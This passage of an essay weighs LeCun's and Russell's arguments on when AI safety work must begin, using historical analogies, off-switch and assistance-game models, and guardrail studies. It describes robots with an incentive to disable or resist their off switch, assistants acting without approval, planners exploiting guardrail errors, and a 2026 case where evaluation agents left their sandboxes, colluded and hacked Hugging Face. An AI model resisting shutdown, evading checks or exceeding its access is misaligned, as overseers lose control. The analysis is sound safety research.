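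LeCun also expects builders to get plenty of practice at making AI safe, because he thinks AI will pass through levels of intelligence like those of animals. A machine as clever as a cat might break a vase, but it could not take over a power station. Its builders could correct the fault before they tried to build anything cleverer.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that LeCun's argument relied on countermeasures as well as gradual progress. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages as a spam filter does, and breakthroughs to spread so fast that nobody keeps a decisive lead. They also compared his argument with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both men thought human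 extinction would be unacceptable, and they agreed about what current AI can do. They disagreed about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

Slow progress helps only if the lessons from weak machines carry over to strong ones. Successful tests of an off switch on a machine that doesn't understand the switch reveal little about a machine that does and has a reason to prevent its use. The order in which abilities arrive also matters, and AI systems learned to prove theorems before they could clear a table.

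### The jet engine and the Comet

Some research that later proved useful for jet safety did begin in 1920. In February of that year Alan Arnold Griffith, an engineer at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, presented a theory of why solid materials break so easily. A small crack grows when its growth would release more energy than it takes to create the new surfaces. It follows that the stress a cracked piece can bear is proportional to

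1 / √(length of the crack)

so a crack four times as long halves the strength. Griffith was not thinking about jets. A French engineer, Maxime Guillaume, applied for a patent on a turbojet the following year, but nobody built it. Frank Whittle applied for his British patent in 1930 and ran an engine in 1937. The first jet aircraft flew in Germany in 1939, and in May 1952 the De Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers.

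In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet flights, and engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

Investigators put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of each flight. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Each flight had stretched the metal slightly, and cracks had spread from the openings in the cabin wall. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin before the aircraft entered service, and it had lasted about 16,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had already subjected that section to unusually high pressure, which strengthened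 the metal around the openings and made the result misleading.

This history supports LeCun in one important respect, because engineers found the Comet's fault by studying real aircraft, and their discoveries made later airliners much safer. Griffith's theory had not prevented the crashes, because he had developed it for brittle materials such as glass and engineers had not yet adapted it to aircraft metal. Thorough testing before the first passenger flight had not prevented them either.

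They could do so because the crashes left nearly everyone else alive to investigate. When their first repair failed, they could try again, but Russell worries about failures that would not allow a second attempt. Engineers also had time. Whittle's patent came 22 years before the Comet's first passenger flight, and the redesigned Comet did not return to passenger service until October 1958, four and a half years after the grounding. If the length of task that AI agents can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 33,000-fold over four and a half years. A similar investigation in AI would therefore require developers to stop while it went on, and LeCun told his audience in Seoul that he opposed calls to slow down.

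The date LeCun chose as too early for regulation is also awkward for his argument. In 1926 the United States passed the Air Commerce Act, which required the government to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes. Congress was not thinking about jets, but by the time they arrived, officials had decades of experience with these tasks.

### Control rods in Chicago

Nuclear engineers could not wait for an accident to teach them how to control a reactor. The first reactor had its controls ready when Enrico Fermi's team started it under the stands of a Chicago sports ground on 2 December 1942. The main controls were rods covered in cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. The team pulled the last rod out a little at a time and measured the neutrons after each move. An emergency rod hung from a rope, and three men stood ready to flood the reactor with a cadmium solution.

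The team knew how fast the reaction would grow. At its peak that day, each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and a generation lasted roughly a thousandth of a second. On those figures alone, the reaction would have grown about 400-fold in ten seconds. But physicists had found in 1939 that a small fraction of the neutrons come out seconds late. These late neutrons slowed the growth so much that the reaction took about two minutes to double, which gave a person plenty of time to push in a rod.

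The reactor is a good example of safety work that was complete before the machine first ran, but a weaker one for Russell's view that the work should start before there is a design. Fermi and Szilard had settled on the basic arrangement of uranium and graphite in 1939, so the team had about three years to prepare. They needed less time because physicists had measured in the mid-1930s, for other reasons, how well cadmium absorbs neutrons. Fermi's team had also built some 30 smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction, so they could approach the dangerous point in measured steps. AI researchers have no measurement like the neutron count that would show how close a system is to escaping control.

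### Asteroids, aliens and Mars

In *Human Compatible*, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes, Russell says the right time to worry about a threat depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the threat will arrive. He gives the example of a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. People would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not know in advance how much time they needed. In *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), his slides for a conference, Russell uses the same example with a collision in 2066 and asks when people should have started to worry about climate change.

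The asteroid example refutes the claim that a distant danger can always wait, but it makes early work on AI look easier than it is. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and the date of impact, and they know what has to change. By a rough calculation that ignores some details of the orbit, engineers could move an asteroid off course by 6,400 kilometres, the radius of the Earth, by changing its speed by about 20 centimetres a second if they acted a year ahead, but only about 2 if they acted ten years ahead. But LeCun's point is that early research on a machine whose design is unknown may be less useful than late research.

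A closer comparison would be an asteroid that nobody has found yet. Even then, some preparation makes sense. Astronomers search the sky for such objects, and in September 2022 NASA successfully tested a way to change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into a harmless one called Dimorphos.

Russell has also compared AI to an alien civilisation. In *Stephen Hawking* (2014), a newspaper article he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, the aliens announce that they will arrive in a few decades and humanity replies, "OK, call us when you get here". In the version from *Human Compatible* that TIME retells, they give 30 to 50 years' notice by email and get an out-of-office reply. The comparison allows for ignorance about AI's design, since nobody on Earth knows what the aliens are like. But the aliens already exist, have their own goals and have announced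 a date, whereas people will build AI and can choose its goals. LeCun can therefore reasonably object that the comparison leaves out the means of control he trusts most, though Russell answers that people regularly choose goals badly.

Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, likened worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied in his slides that the world was behaving as if it were spending billions to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what people would breathe.

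Ng chose a danger that would come with a very long warning. A colony of 1,000 people that grew by 2 percent a year would take about 350 years to reach a million. Russell chose a lack of air, which kills within minutes of arrival. Each man therefore assumed his conclusion when he chose his example. Russell is right that companies are investing enormous sums in reaching human-level AI. But everyone on a Mars mission would know they needed air, and no sane crew would leave without it. LeCun thinks AI companies will be just as careful, because nobody wants to own a machine that disobeys. The comparison with Mars can't show whether the important dangers of AI are as obvious as a lack of air.

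### When waiting is safe

All these comparisons depend on how much time there is and how much the work needs. Safety work has to begin within D + I − L years, where D is the time until the design, I the design-to-danger interval and L the lead time. Researchers who wait for the design begin after D years, which is early enough only if

I ≥ L

If safety work takes 10 years and human-level AI arrives 4 years after its design, researchers who wait for the design will finish 6 years too late, no matter when the design appears.

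LeCun's position depends on both lengths. Animal levels would make the interval long, and his belief that engineers can add guardrails as they build makes the lead time short. Russell thinks the last steps could happen "overnight" and that safety might take longer than those steps. The following figures are only illustrations:

| | Lead time of 5 years | Lead time of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress: interval of 15 years | 10 years to spare | 5 years missing |
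| Sudden progress: interval of 1 year | 4 years missing | 19 years missing |

With these figures, waiting is safe only if LeCun is right on both points. Gradual progress alone would not be enough if the safety problem turned out to be very hard.

There is little direct evidence about either length. Dafoe and Russell note that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener clearly described the problem of machines with badly chosen goals, and that researchers still had not solved it 56 years later. Hardly anyone worked on the problem for most of those years, so this is weak evidence that safety work needs a long lead time.

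In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about three years. McCarthy was half joking, but his remark fits Russell's view that the ideas may take a very long time to come and the engineering after them may not. LeCun can point to a longer interval, the 22 years between Whittle's patent and the first jet passengers.

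LeCun's own expectations leave less time to wait than his comparison with 1920 suggests. According to *Munk AI debate*, a blog post about a public debate in June 2023, he thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years through research like his own. If safety work needs a lead time of ten years, and such a machine could do severe harm as soon as it arrived, the work would have to start between 2018 and 2033.

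A company might try to make up for lost time by hiring more people once it has a design, but whether that works depends on how much of the research has to be done in sequence. Suppose that three of the ten years of work must be done in sequence, and that any number of people can share the other seven. With seven times the staff, the work would take 3 + 7/7 = 4 years, which just fits the interval. If five of the years had to be done in sequence, no amount of hiring would be enough.

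AI could also do some of the work. If it doubled the speed of both safety research and building the machine, the lead time would fall to five years and the interval to two, so researchers would still be three years short. The shortfall could even grow if AI helped builders more than safety researchers. That could happen because builders can often measure whether a change has improved their system, while safety researchers often can't.

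### What early work is worth

LeCun's complaint about wasted effort can be put into the same calculation. Let w be the value of a year of work before the design, compared with a year of work after it. Then E early years and the I years of the interval are enough if

wE + I ≥ L

With the same ten-year lead time and four-year interval, early work has to fill a gap of six years:

| Value of an early year, compared with a later one | Early years needed |
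|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 60 |

So if early work is worth 0.3 times as much as later work, researchers have to start 20 years before the design. Because later work alone would not be enough, the inefficiency of early work is a reason to start sooner, although inefficiency is usually a reason to wait. LeCun's objection succeeds only if early work is worth almost nothing or if later work would be enough on its own.

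The philosopher Toby Ord's guess at w is closer to LeCun's view than to Russell's. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord says people are "nearsighted" about time. A researcher who spends ten years on a distant risk may choose the wrong risk or approach, or do something that better tools would later have made easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. At that value, even 60 years of early work would not close the gap.

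Ord did not recommend waiting, however, because he thought some kinds of work are worth more when done early, such as finding out which problems matter, training researchers and persuading others to join. An hour of recruitment might produce a hundred hours of research later. He also thought some specific research should start early, because it helps to show whether a risk is real and makes the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. He accepted that research that requires a long series of steps needs an early start, but he was least sure about this factor, since the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most.

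His advice relied on surveys that gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2040 or 2050. If it arrives much earlier, people who spent the first decade recruiting will have less time to use their recruits.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, the leader of the Oxford project that Kumar describes, tried to allow for this uncertainty. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. He assumed that going from 10 researchers to 20 improves the chance of success as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra researcher therefore matters most where few others will have time to contribute, and that is the early scenario. He multiplied three ratios, using the median guesses of a few colleagues:

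- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come in the early period as in the later one.
- Work aimed at the early period was 1.5 times as well directed, because people could see more clearly what it would need.
- The later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though the early scenario was much less likely. A second model assumed that work done now attracts more work later. It gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, where 3 is the ratio of past work on the two problems, so it slightly favoured the later scenario.

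These guesses came from between five and eight people at one institute, and they varied so much that the first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest guesses and 153 with the highest. The models are more useful for showing what would change the answer. If someone now thinks AI is equally likely to come in either period, and keeps the other guesses, the results rise to 15 and 3, and both models favour preparing for early arrival. Ord later added Cotton-Barratt's argument to his own paper as a reason to do more specific research early.

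David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily when it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, habits and industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, supports LeCun's point that early researchers lack information and Russell's point that those who start late may lack the power to act.

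Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and quickly if they have misjudged the effects. This doesn't require predicting the particular harm. LeCun accepted the principle in 2019, when he wrote that people must be able to update a machine's objective. He and Russell therefore disagree mainly about how hard it will be to keep that ability.

LeCun and Russell may also disagree less about the next step than their comparisons suggest. Russell's asteroid comparison implies a worldwide emergency project, but he ends his chapter on the debate with a joke that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic, and differ only in which they mention first.

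### Stopping at a checkpoint

Another argument for waiting is that people will have several chances to stop before a machine becomes dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from books and press articles. According to the argument, people can decline to build a superintelligent machine, or if they build one, they can keep control of the energy and chips it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, and switch it off if it misbehaves. If each of these checkpoints offers a real chance to intervene, people can prevent a catastrophe.

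Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after the machine exists are weak, because a superintelligent machine could make money, manipulate people, break into computer systems and copy itself before anyone switched it off. This claim follows almost directly from their definition of superintelligence, which covers planning and persuasion as well as science. The claim is less convincing for a machine at about human level, which might need a large data centre and make mistakes that its owners notice. The argument for checkpoints is strongest if AI stays at that level for years, as LeCun expects.

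Swoboda and colleagues find the decision whether to build the machine more promising, but it requires people to cooperate. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that Russell and others called for in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the companies will behave better when more money is at stake.

People must also recognise the danger in time. New abilities have often surprised the developers of AI systems, and researchers still understand little of what happens inside a large network. Anyone who waits for a design may also have trouble recognising it, as Fermi's team did with fission and LeCun did with AI for mathematics. If the interval is four years and researchers recognise a design for human-level AI two years late, they have only two years left. With a lead time of ten years, the shortfall grows from six years to eight.

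## Safety methods that do and do not depend on the design

Early safety work has value only if its results still apply once human-level AI exists. Russell's argument about a robot that fetches coffee assumes only that the robot pursues a goal, so it doesn't depend on the robot's design. LeCun would make AI safe by building rules into the part that makes plans, so his method works only for machines that have such a part.

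### The coffee robot

Russell stated his argument as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions, chance affects what follows, and each outcome has a reward. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and it can disable the switch without losing any reward.

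| Choice | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.95 |
| Disable the switch | 1 |

A robot that maximises its average reward would disable its off switch even if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

LeCun replied that designers would put "safeguard terms" in the objective, and in this example they work. If the robot loses c points for disabling the switch, it gets 1 − c for doing so, which is worse than 0.95 whenever c is above 0.05. In general, the penalty has to exceed

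p × R

where p is the chance that someone switches the robot off and R is the reward for finishing the job. A penalty of 0.06 is enough for one cup of coffee. But a robot with a 50 percent chance of losing a job worth 100 points would accept any penalty below 50 to keep going. People are also most likely to reach for the switch when the robot is doing something wrong, so p is highest when the switch matters most.

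Even an enormous penalty would cover only the act the designers had named. The robot could still lock the kitchen door, mislead the person about what it was doing or copy its program to another computer. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Richard Mallah, who took Russell's side, said there were too many such caveats to add each one to an objective. Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine.

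LeCun expected designers to add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved. He thought this would be much easier than correcting people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. However, Russell's arithmetic also applies to changes of objective. If a robot gets one point for fetching coffee and nothing for fetching tea, and there is a 5 percent chance that people will tell it to fetch tea instead, it averages 0.95 points if it allows the change and 1 if it prevents it. Designers therefore have to build a machine that allows such changes before they can rely on correcting it later.

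Zador questioned whether attacking a person would ever be the robot's best plan, since people might retaliate. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural answer. To add retaliation to the same model, let q be the probability that an attack ends in the robot's destruction before it delivers the coffee. Attacking is then worth 1 − q, so it is the better choice only when q is below 5 percent. This would deter a weak robot, but a more capable one could make q much lower. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself without killing anyone, for example by putting a force field around its switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

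Alex Turner, a researcher who was trying to prove a general version of instrumental convergence in 2019, later called the whole debate confused. He thought the participants should have argued about how likely it is, given a particular environment and the objectives people might plausibly choose, that seeking power is the best strategy or that training will produce a machine that seeks it. Russell's example proves that some simple objectives lead to power-seeking, and LeCun's penalty proves that others do not, but neither shows which kind a real project is likely to end up with.

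*Fetch The Coffee!*, an online essay responding to the debate, makes a better case for LeCun's position than he did. A general-purpose robot told to "fetch the coffee" has to work out many things that nobody has told it, such as whose coffee it is, whether it may arrive frozen and whether a downloaded picture of a cup would do. A robot that gets all this right would probably also know that the person does not want anyone killed. Language models support this part of the argument, since a chatbot can easily list dozens of unstated conditions on a request for coffee.

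A machine can know what someone wants without aiming at it. A reply to the essay imagines a machine whose real objective is to satisfy as many requests as possible. It understands requests for coffee perfectly, but it decides to breed creatures that constantly make easy requests. Language models have made Mallah's problem of listing the caveats much easier, but designers still have to make a machine act on the list.

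### Assistance games

Russell proposes replacing fixed objectives for machines with assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the idea with Russell, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the machine has to learn the goal by interacting with the person.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) used a very small assistance game to find out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take a planned action without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

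*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. A digital assistant is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It doesn't know how much the booking would benefit her, and treats every value from −40 to +60 as equally likely.

- If it books at once, the average value is 10, the midpoint of the range.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
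- If it asks Alice, she says yes whenever the value is positive. This has a 60 percent chance of happening, and the average value is then 30. If she says no, the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Asking is worth 8 points more than booking at once because Alice rejects the bad cases, which have a 40 percent chance and an average value of −20. More generally, if U is the unknown value of an action to the person, asking is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off, and it is greater than both if the robot assigns some probability to a good outcome and some to a bad one.

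The assistant treats Alice's answer as evidence about its goal, while the coffee robot treats the switch as unrelated to whether fetching coffee is a good idea. If Alice answered at random and said yes 60 percent of the time, asking would have an expected value of only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the assistant would book the hotel without asking.

The proof depends on how the robot makes decisions and on what it believes about people, but not on how it sees, learns or stores information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore work it out without a design for human-level AI.

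### When the robot stops deferring

The result relies on several assumptions. The assistant must aim only to benefit Alice, choose the option with the highest expected value and start with a reasonable estimate of what she might want. Alice must judge the proposal correctly and know everything relevant that the assistant knows. Asking her must have no downside. Researchers, including some in Russell's group, have shown how the result fails when these assumptions do not hold.

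Neth considers an assistant that is more confident about the hotel and puts its value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the benefit of asking has shrunk to half a point. He then supposes that Alice sometimes gives a misleading answer, perhaps because she is lying or deceiving herself. If this happens more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant does better by booking without permission. The same calculation for other ranges gives:

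| Range of possible values | Book at once | Ask Alice | Rate of misleading answers at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 10 to 110 | 60 | 60 | Any above zero |

In the last row, the assistant is certain that Alice would like the hotel, so it has no reason to ask her, even if it is wrong. Neth points out that giving a machine the right initial beliefs about human preferences may be as hard as giving it the right objective, which is the problem that the machine's uncertainty was supposed to avoid. This is a serious objection because Russell wants a guarantee, and the guarantee depends on beliefs that nobody knows how to specify.

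Learning can also remove a machine's incentive to ask people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares the machine's goal to a message in a sealed envelope. The machine guesses that the message is about making paperclips, and stops when someone tells it the guess is wrong. The "fully updated" in the title refers to the worry that once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it no longer has a reason to listen to them.

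A machine should sometimes ignore a person's instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes later work by Milli, Russell and others, who found that a machine can help an imperfect person more by acting on their underlying preferences than by obeying every instruction. But the machine has to judge who is making a mistake, and a much more intelligent machine might treat every adult the way the car treats the toddler.

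Even a perfectly rational person can be bypassed by a helpful machine that has private information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, again with Russell, show this with an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code is written for either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The person knows which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

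| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The assistant can do better by asking only about code for version 2.0 and running code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst result of running that code is −1. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

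If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could approve only matching code, and the average would rise to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication or giving the person more information can make a machine defer less. This matters for advanced AI because a machine that knows far more than its users probably cannot tell them everything relevant.

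Asking also takes time. If the delay lowers Alice's payoff by more than 8 points in the original hotel example, or by more than half a point in Neth's version, the assistant will not ask. An agent that takes thousands of steps cannot stop for permission at every one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves recognised that if the robot can learn about the person's preferences in some other way, it might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

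Researchers have since tried to repair the theory. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result requires a machine that already tries to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a method for converting any goal into one that accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) finds a small set of reward functions that guarantees deference in a version of the off-switch game with private information. Engineers would still have to build a machine that reliably pursues the reward they give it.

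### Guardrails in the objective

In August 2025, LeCun responded to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI needs something like maternal instincts. According to Crest Africa, LeCun said he would hardwire AI systems so that they could act only to complete the objectives people gave them, "subject to guardrails". The guardrails would include submission to humans, empathy, and many simpler rules, such as not running people over.

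With guardrails, the planner in his architecture would choose the actions whose predicted states s_1, …, s_T minimise

C(s_1) + … + C(s_T), subject to g_i(s_t) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i and every step t

where g_i is above zero if a state breaks rule i. Suppose a robot can carry a cup along a route that takes 4 seconds but knocks over a vase, or along one that takes 10 seconds and does no damage. If the cost is the time taken plus a penalty of 3 for breaking the vase, the robot still chooses the short route, because 4 + 3 is less than 10. A strict rule against breaking vases excludes that route, so nobody has to work out how large the penalty should be.

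A strict rule creates a different difficulty, because predictions are uncertain. Every route has a small chance of ending in a broken vase, so a robot that is allowed to take no risk cannot move. Engineers therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

In the talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun contrasts this approach with the fine-tuning that developers use to make language models safe. Fine-tuning covers only a sample of the prompts people will try, whereas guardrails in a planner would apply to every plan, including plans for situations nobody anticipated. He told Manyika that a pure language model produces its answer without any search or optimisation, so it has no planner in which engineers could put such guardrails.

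This would be an improvement if the machine could recognise harm. A sensor can measure the distance to a wall, but a program has to learn from examples what a person in pain looks like. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) imagines people rating video images for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to reproduce the ratings, and engineers freeze it inside the module that calculates costs. The planner then searches for actions that earn high scores. It might strap people to beds and give them heroin until they thank it, or watch videos with strange textures that fool the network.

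Planning makes a small error rate much more dangerous. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC considered 8,000 possible movements at each step. Suppose that 2,000 of them were dangerous and that a guardrail wrongly approved one dangerous movement in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is

1 − 0.999^2000

or about 86 percent. If the dangerous movements are shortcuts, the planner will choose one that the guardrail has missed. Much the same happened to the Go program KataGo, whose evaluations were nearly always right until an opponent searched for the positions it misjudged. In LeCun's machine, the planner itself would do the searching.

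Even a perfect rule would fail if the world model predicted the wrong result. Existing planners plan only seconds ahead, and the critic, the network that estimates the costs of more distant states, is also learned and can be wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, warns that machines can exploit badly specified constraints. It recommends treating the stated reward as uncertain and planning cautiously, so Russell's idea that machines should be uncertain about their objectives may be useful inside LeCun's planner.

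Byrnes also objects to some of the drives LeCun suggested for his machine, including hunger, pain and curiosity. A machine driven to avoid a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if people might refuse to recharge it. Engineers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks a machine may need curiosity to learn at all.

LeCun wants the basic costs to be unchangeable, which also conflicts with his 2019 view that people must be able to update a machine's objective. Fixed costs would protect the guardrails from hackers and from the machine itself. But if engineers then found that a guardrail was missing, they would have to switch the machine off and replace the module. The rule about submission to humans would have to make the machine accept this, so that rule would have to work the first time.

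### Bengio's AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio would avoid giving the most capable systems goals of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes his proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It could answer questions directly or check the actions that another AI proposes. For each proposed action, it would estimate the probability of harm, and a program would block the action if that probability was above a chosen limit.

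Russell's coffee argument does not apply directly to such a predictor, because it gets no reward for what happens in the world and so has nothing to gain by disabling its off switch. The agent whose actions it checks may still have goals, however, so safety depends on the predictor's estimates and on where people set the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing harm. Every action passes, but the chance of at least one harmful result is more than 99 percent. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole task, so the Scientist AI has to predict far ahead, as LeCun's planner does.

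The proposal uses language models as guardrails at first and would later replace them with a world model that tracks its own uncertainty. It also notes that if the system assigns a scenario practically zero probability, its estimates of what would follow from that scenario are mathematically undefined. That could be a serious weakness when another AI proposes something entirely new.

### Applying the methods to language models

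A language model follows no explicit objective when it answers a question. LeCun made the same point in 2019 about nearly all AI systems. Neth accepts that nothing in the transformer networks behind language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. The coffee robot example therefore does not describe a chatbot, and the off-switch result does not guarantee that a chatbot will defer to anyone.

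The coffee argument applies better to training by reinforcement learning. If people interrupt 5 percent of attempts at a task, and the reward is 1 for a completed attempt and 0 for an interrupted one, the model will average 0.95 if it allows interruptions and 1 if it avoids them. Training will gradually favour avoiding interruption, provided the model sometimes tries this and succeeds. The model could then resist being switched off without ever calculating that doing so helps it.

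Developers can use the same reasoning to prevent this. They could leave interrupted attempts out of the training data, which would remove the difference in reward, or reward the model for stopping when told to. *The Veto Variable* credits Paul Christiano with the idea that such training could make deference stable, but only tests on actual models can show whether it does.

Assistance games have come closer to practical use. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person knows what the finished house should look like. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one. The study had more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20.

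When trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network to predict the person's next actions and the likely rewards, and used a search to choose the assistant's actions. In tests with a simulated person, this assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the person's work from 245 actions to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, as chatbots are in one stage of their training, built 3 percent and saved the person about 4 actions.

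Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The assistant also learned from corrections. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks. These results are good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals, but only indirect evidence about control, because the assistant had no off switch.

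Laidlaw and colleagues describe how developers could train language models in the same way, but leave this to future work. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This would encourage the assistant to ask questions when a request was unclear. The assistant would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would have access to the real task. But the judge would be a learned model too, and an assistant could learn to exploit its mistakes.

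LeCun's guardrails depend less on his architecture than he has suggested, because engineers can put the prediction and the rule outside the language model. The agent proposes an action, a second model predicts the consequences, and a program blocks the action if they look harmful. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) tested guardrails of this type in simulated driving, online shopping and AI assistants. The guardrails did better than filters that block suspicious outputs, at both preventing harm and completing tasks. Training these guardrails requires a simulator that reliably shows which actions are unsafe, and many kinds of work have none. *SafePred* (2026) also reports safer behaviour from agents that use computers, but finds that such guardrails are limited by the quality of the predicting model's reasoning and the written safety policy.

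Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the idea on four language models. In the strictest version, the agent could not carry out an action until a prediction of its consequences had passed a check. The table compares agents without predictions and agents under this rule:

| Model | Safety score on digital tasks | Completion score on digital tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
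|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23% → 22% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20% → 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 28% → 26% |

The rule made all four models safer on digital tasks, although three of them completed less of the work. Only Gemini completed more of the simulated household tasks safely. With the checks, the agents used about six times as many tokens on digital tasks and three times as many on household ones. When the agents received the predictions only as advice, two of the four became less safe on digital tasks.

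In these tests, each language model served as its own world model, so a system like JEPA might predict the household tasks better. But better predictions may not be enough to make an agent safe. Zhao and colleagues found that predictions became less reliable further ahead, which is when delayed harm appears. Some safety gains also remained when they deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider. Even when the researchers checked predictions in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, agents broke safety rules later in the task.

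## The incidents of 2026 and the rules each side wants

LeCun and Russell argued in 2019 about machines that did not exist at the time. In 2026, AI agents from two leading companies broke into real computer systems, so each man could test his view against these failures.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had tens of thousands of agents each try to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox.

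In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened instead. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and got into its servers.

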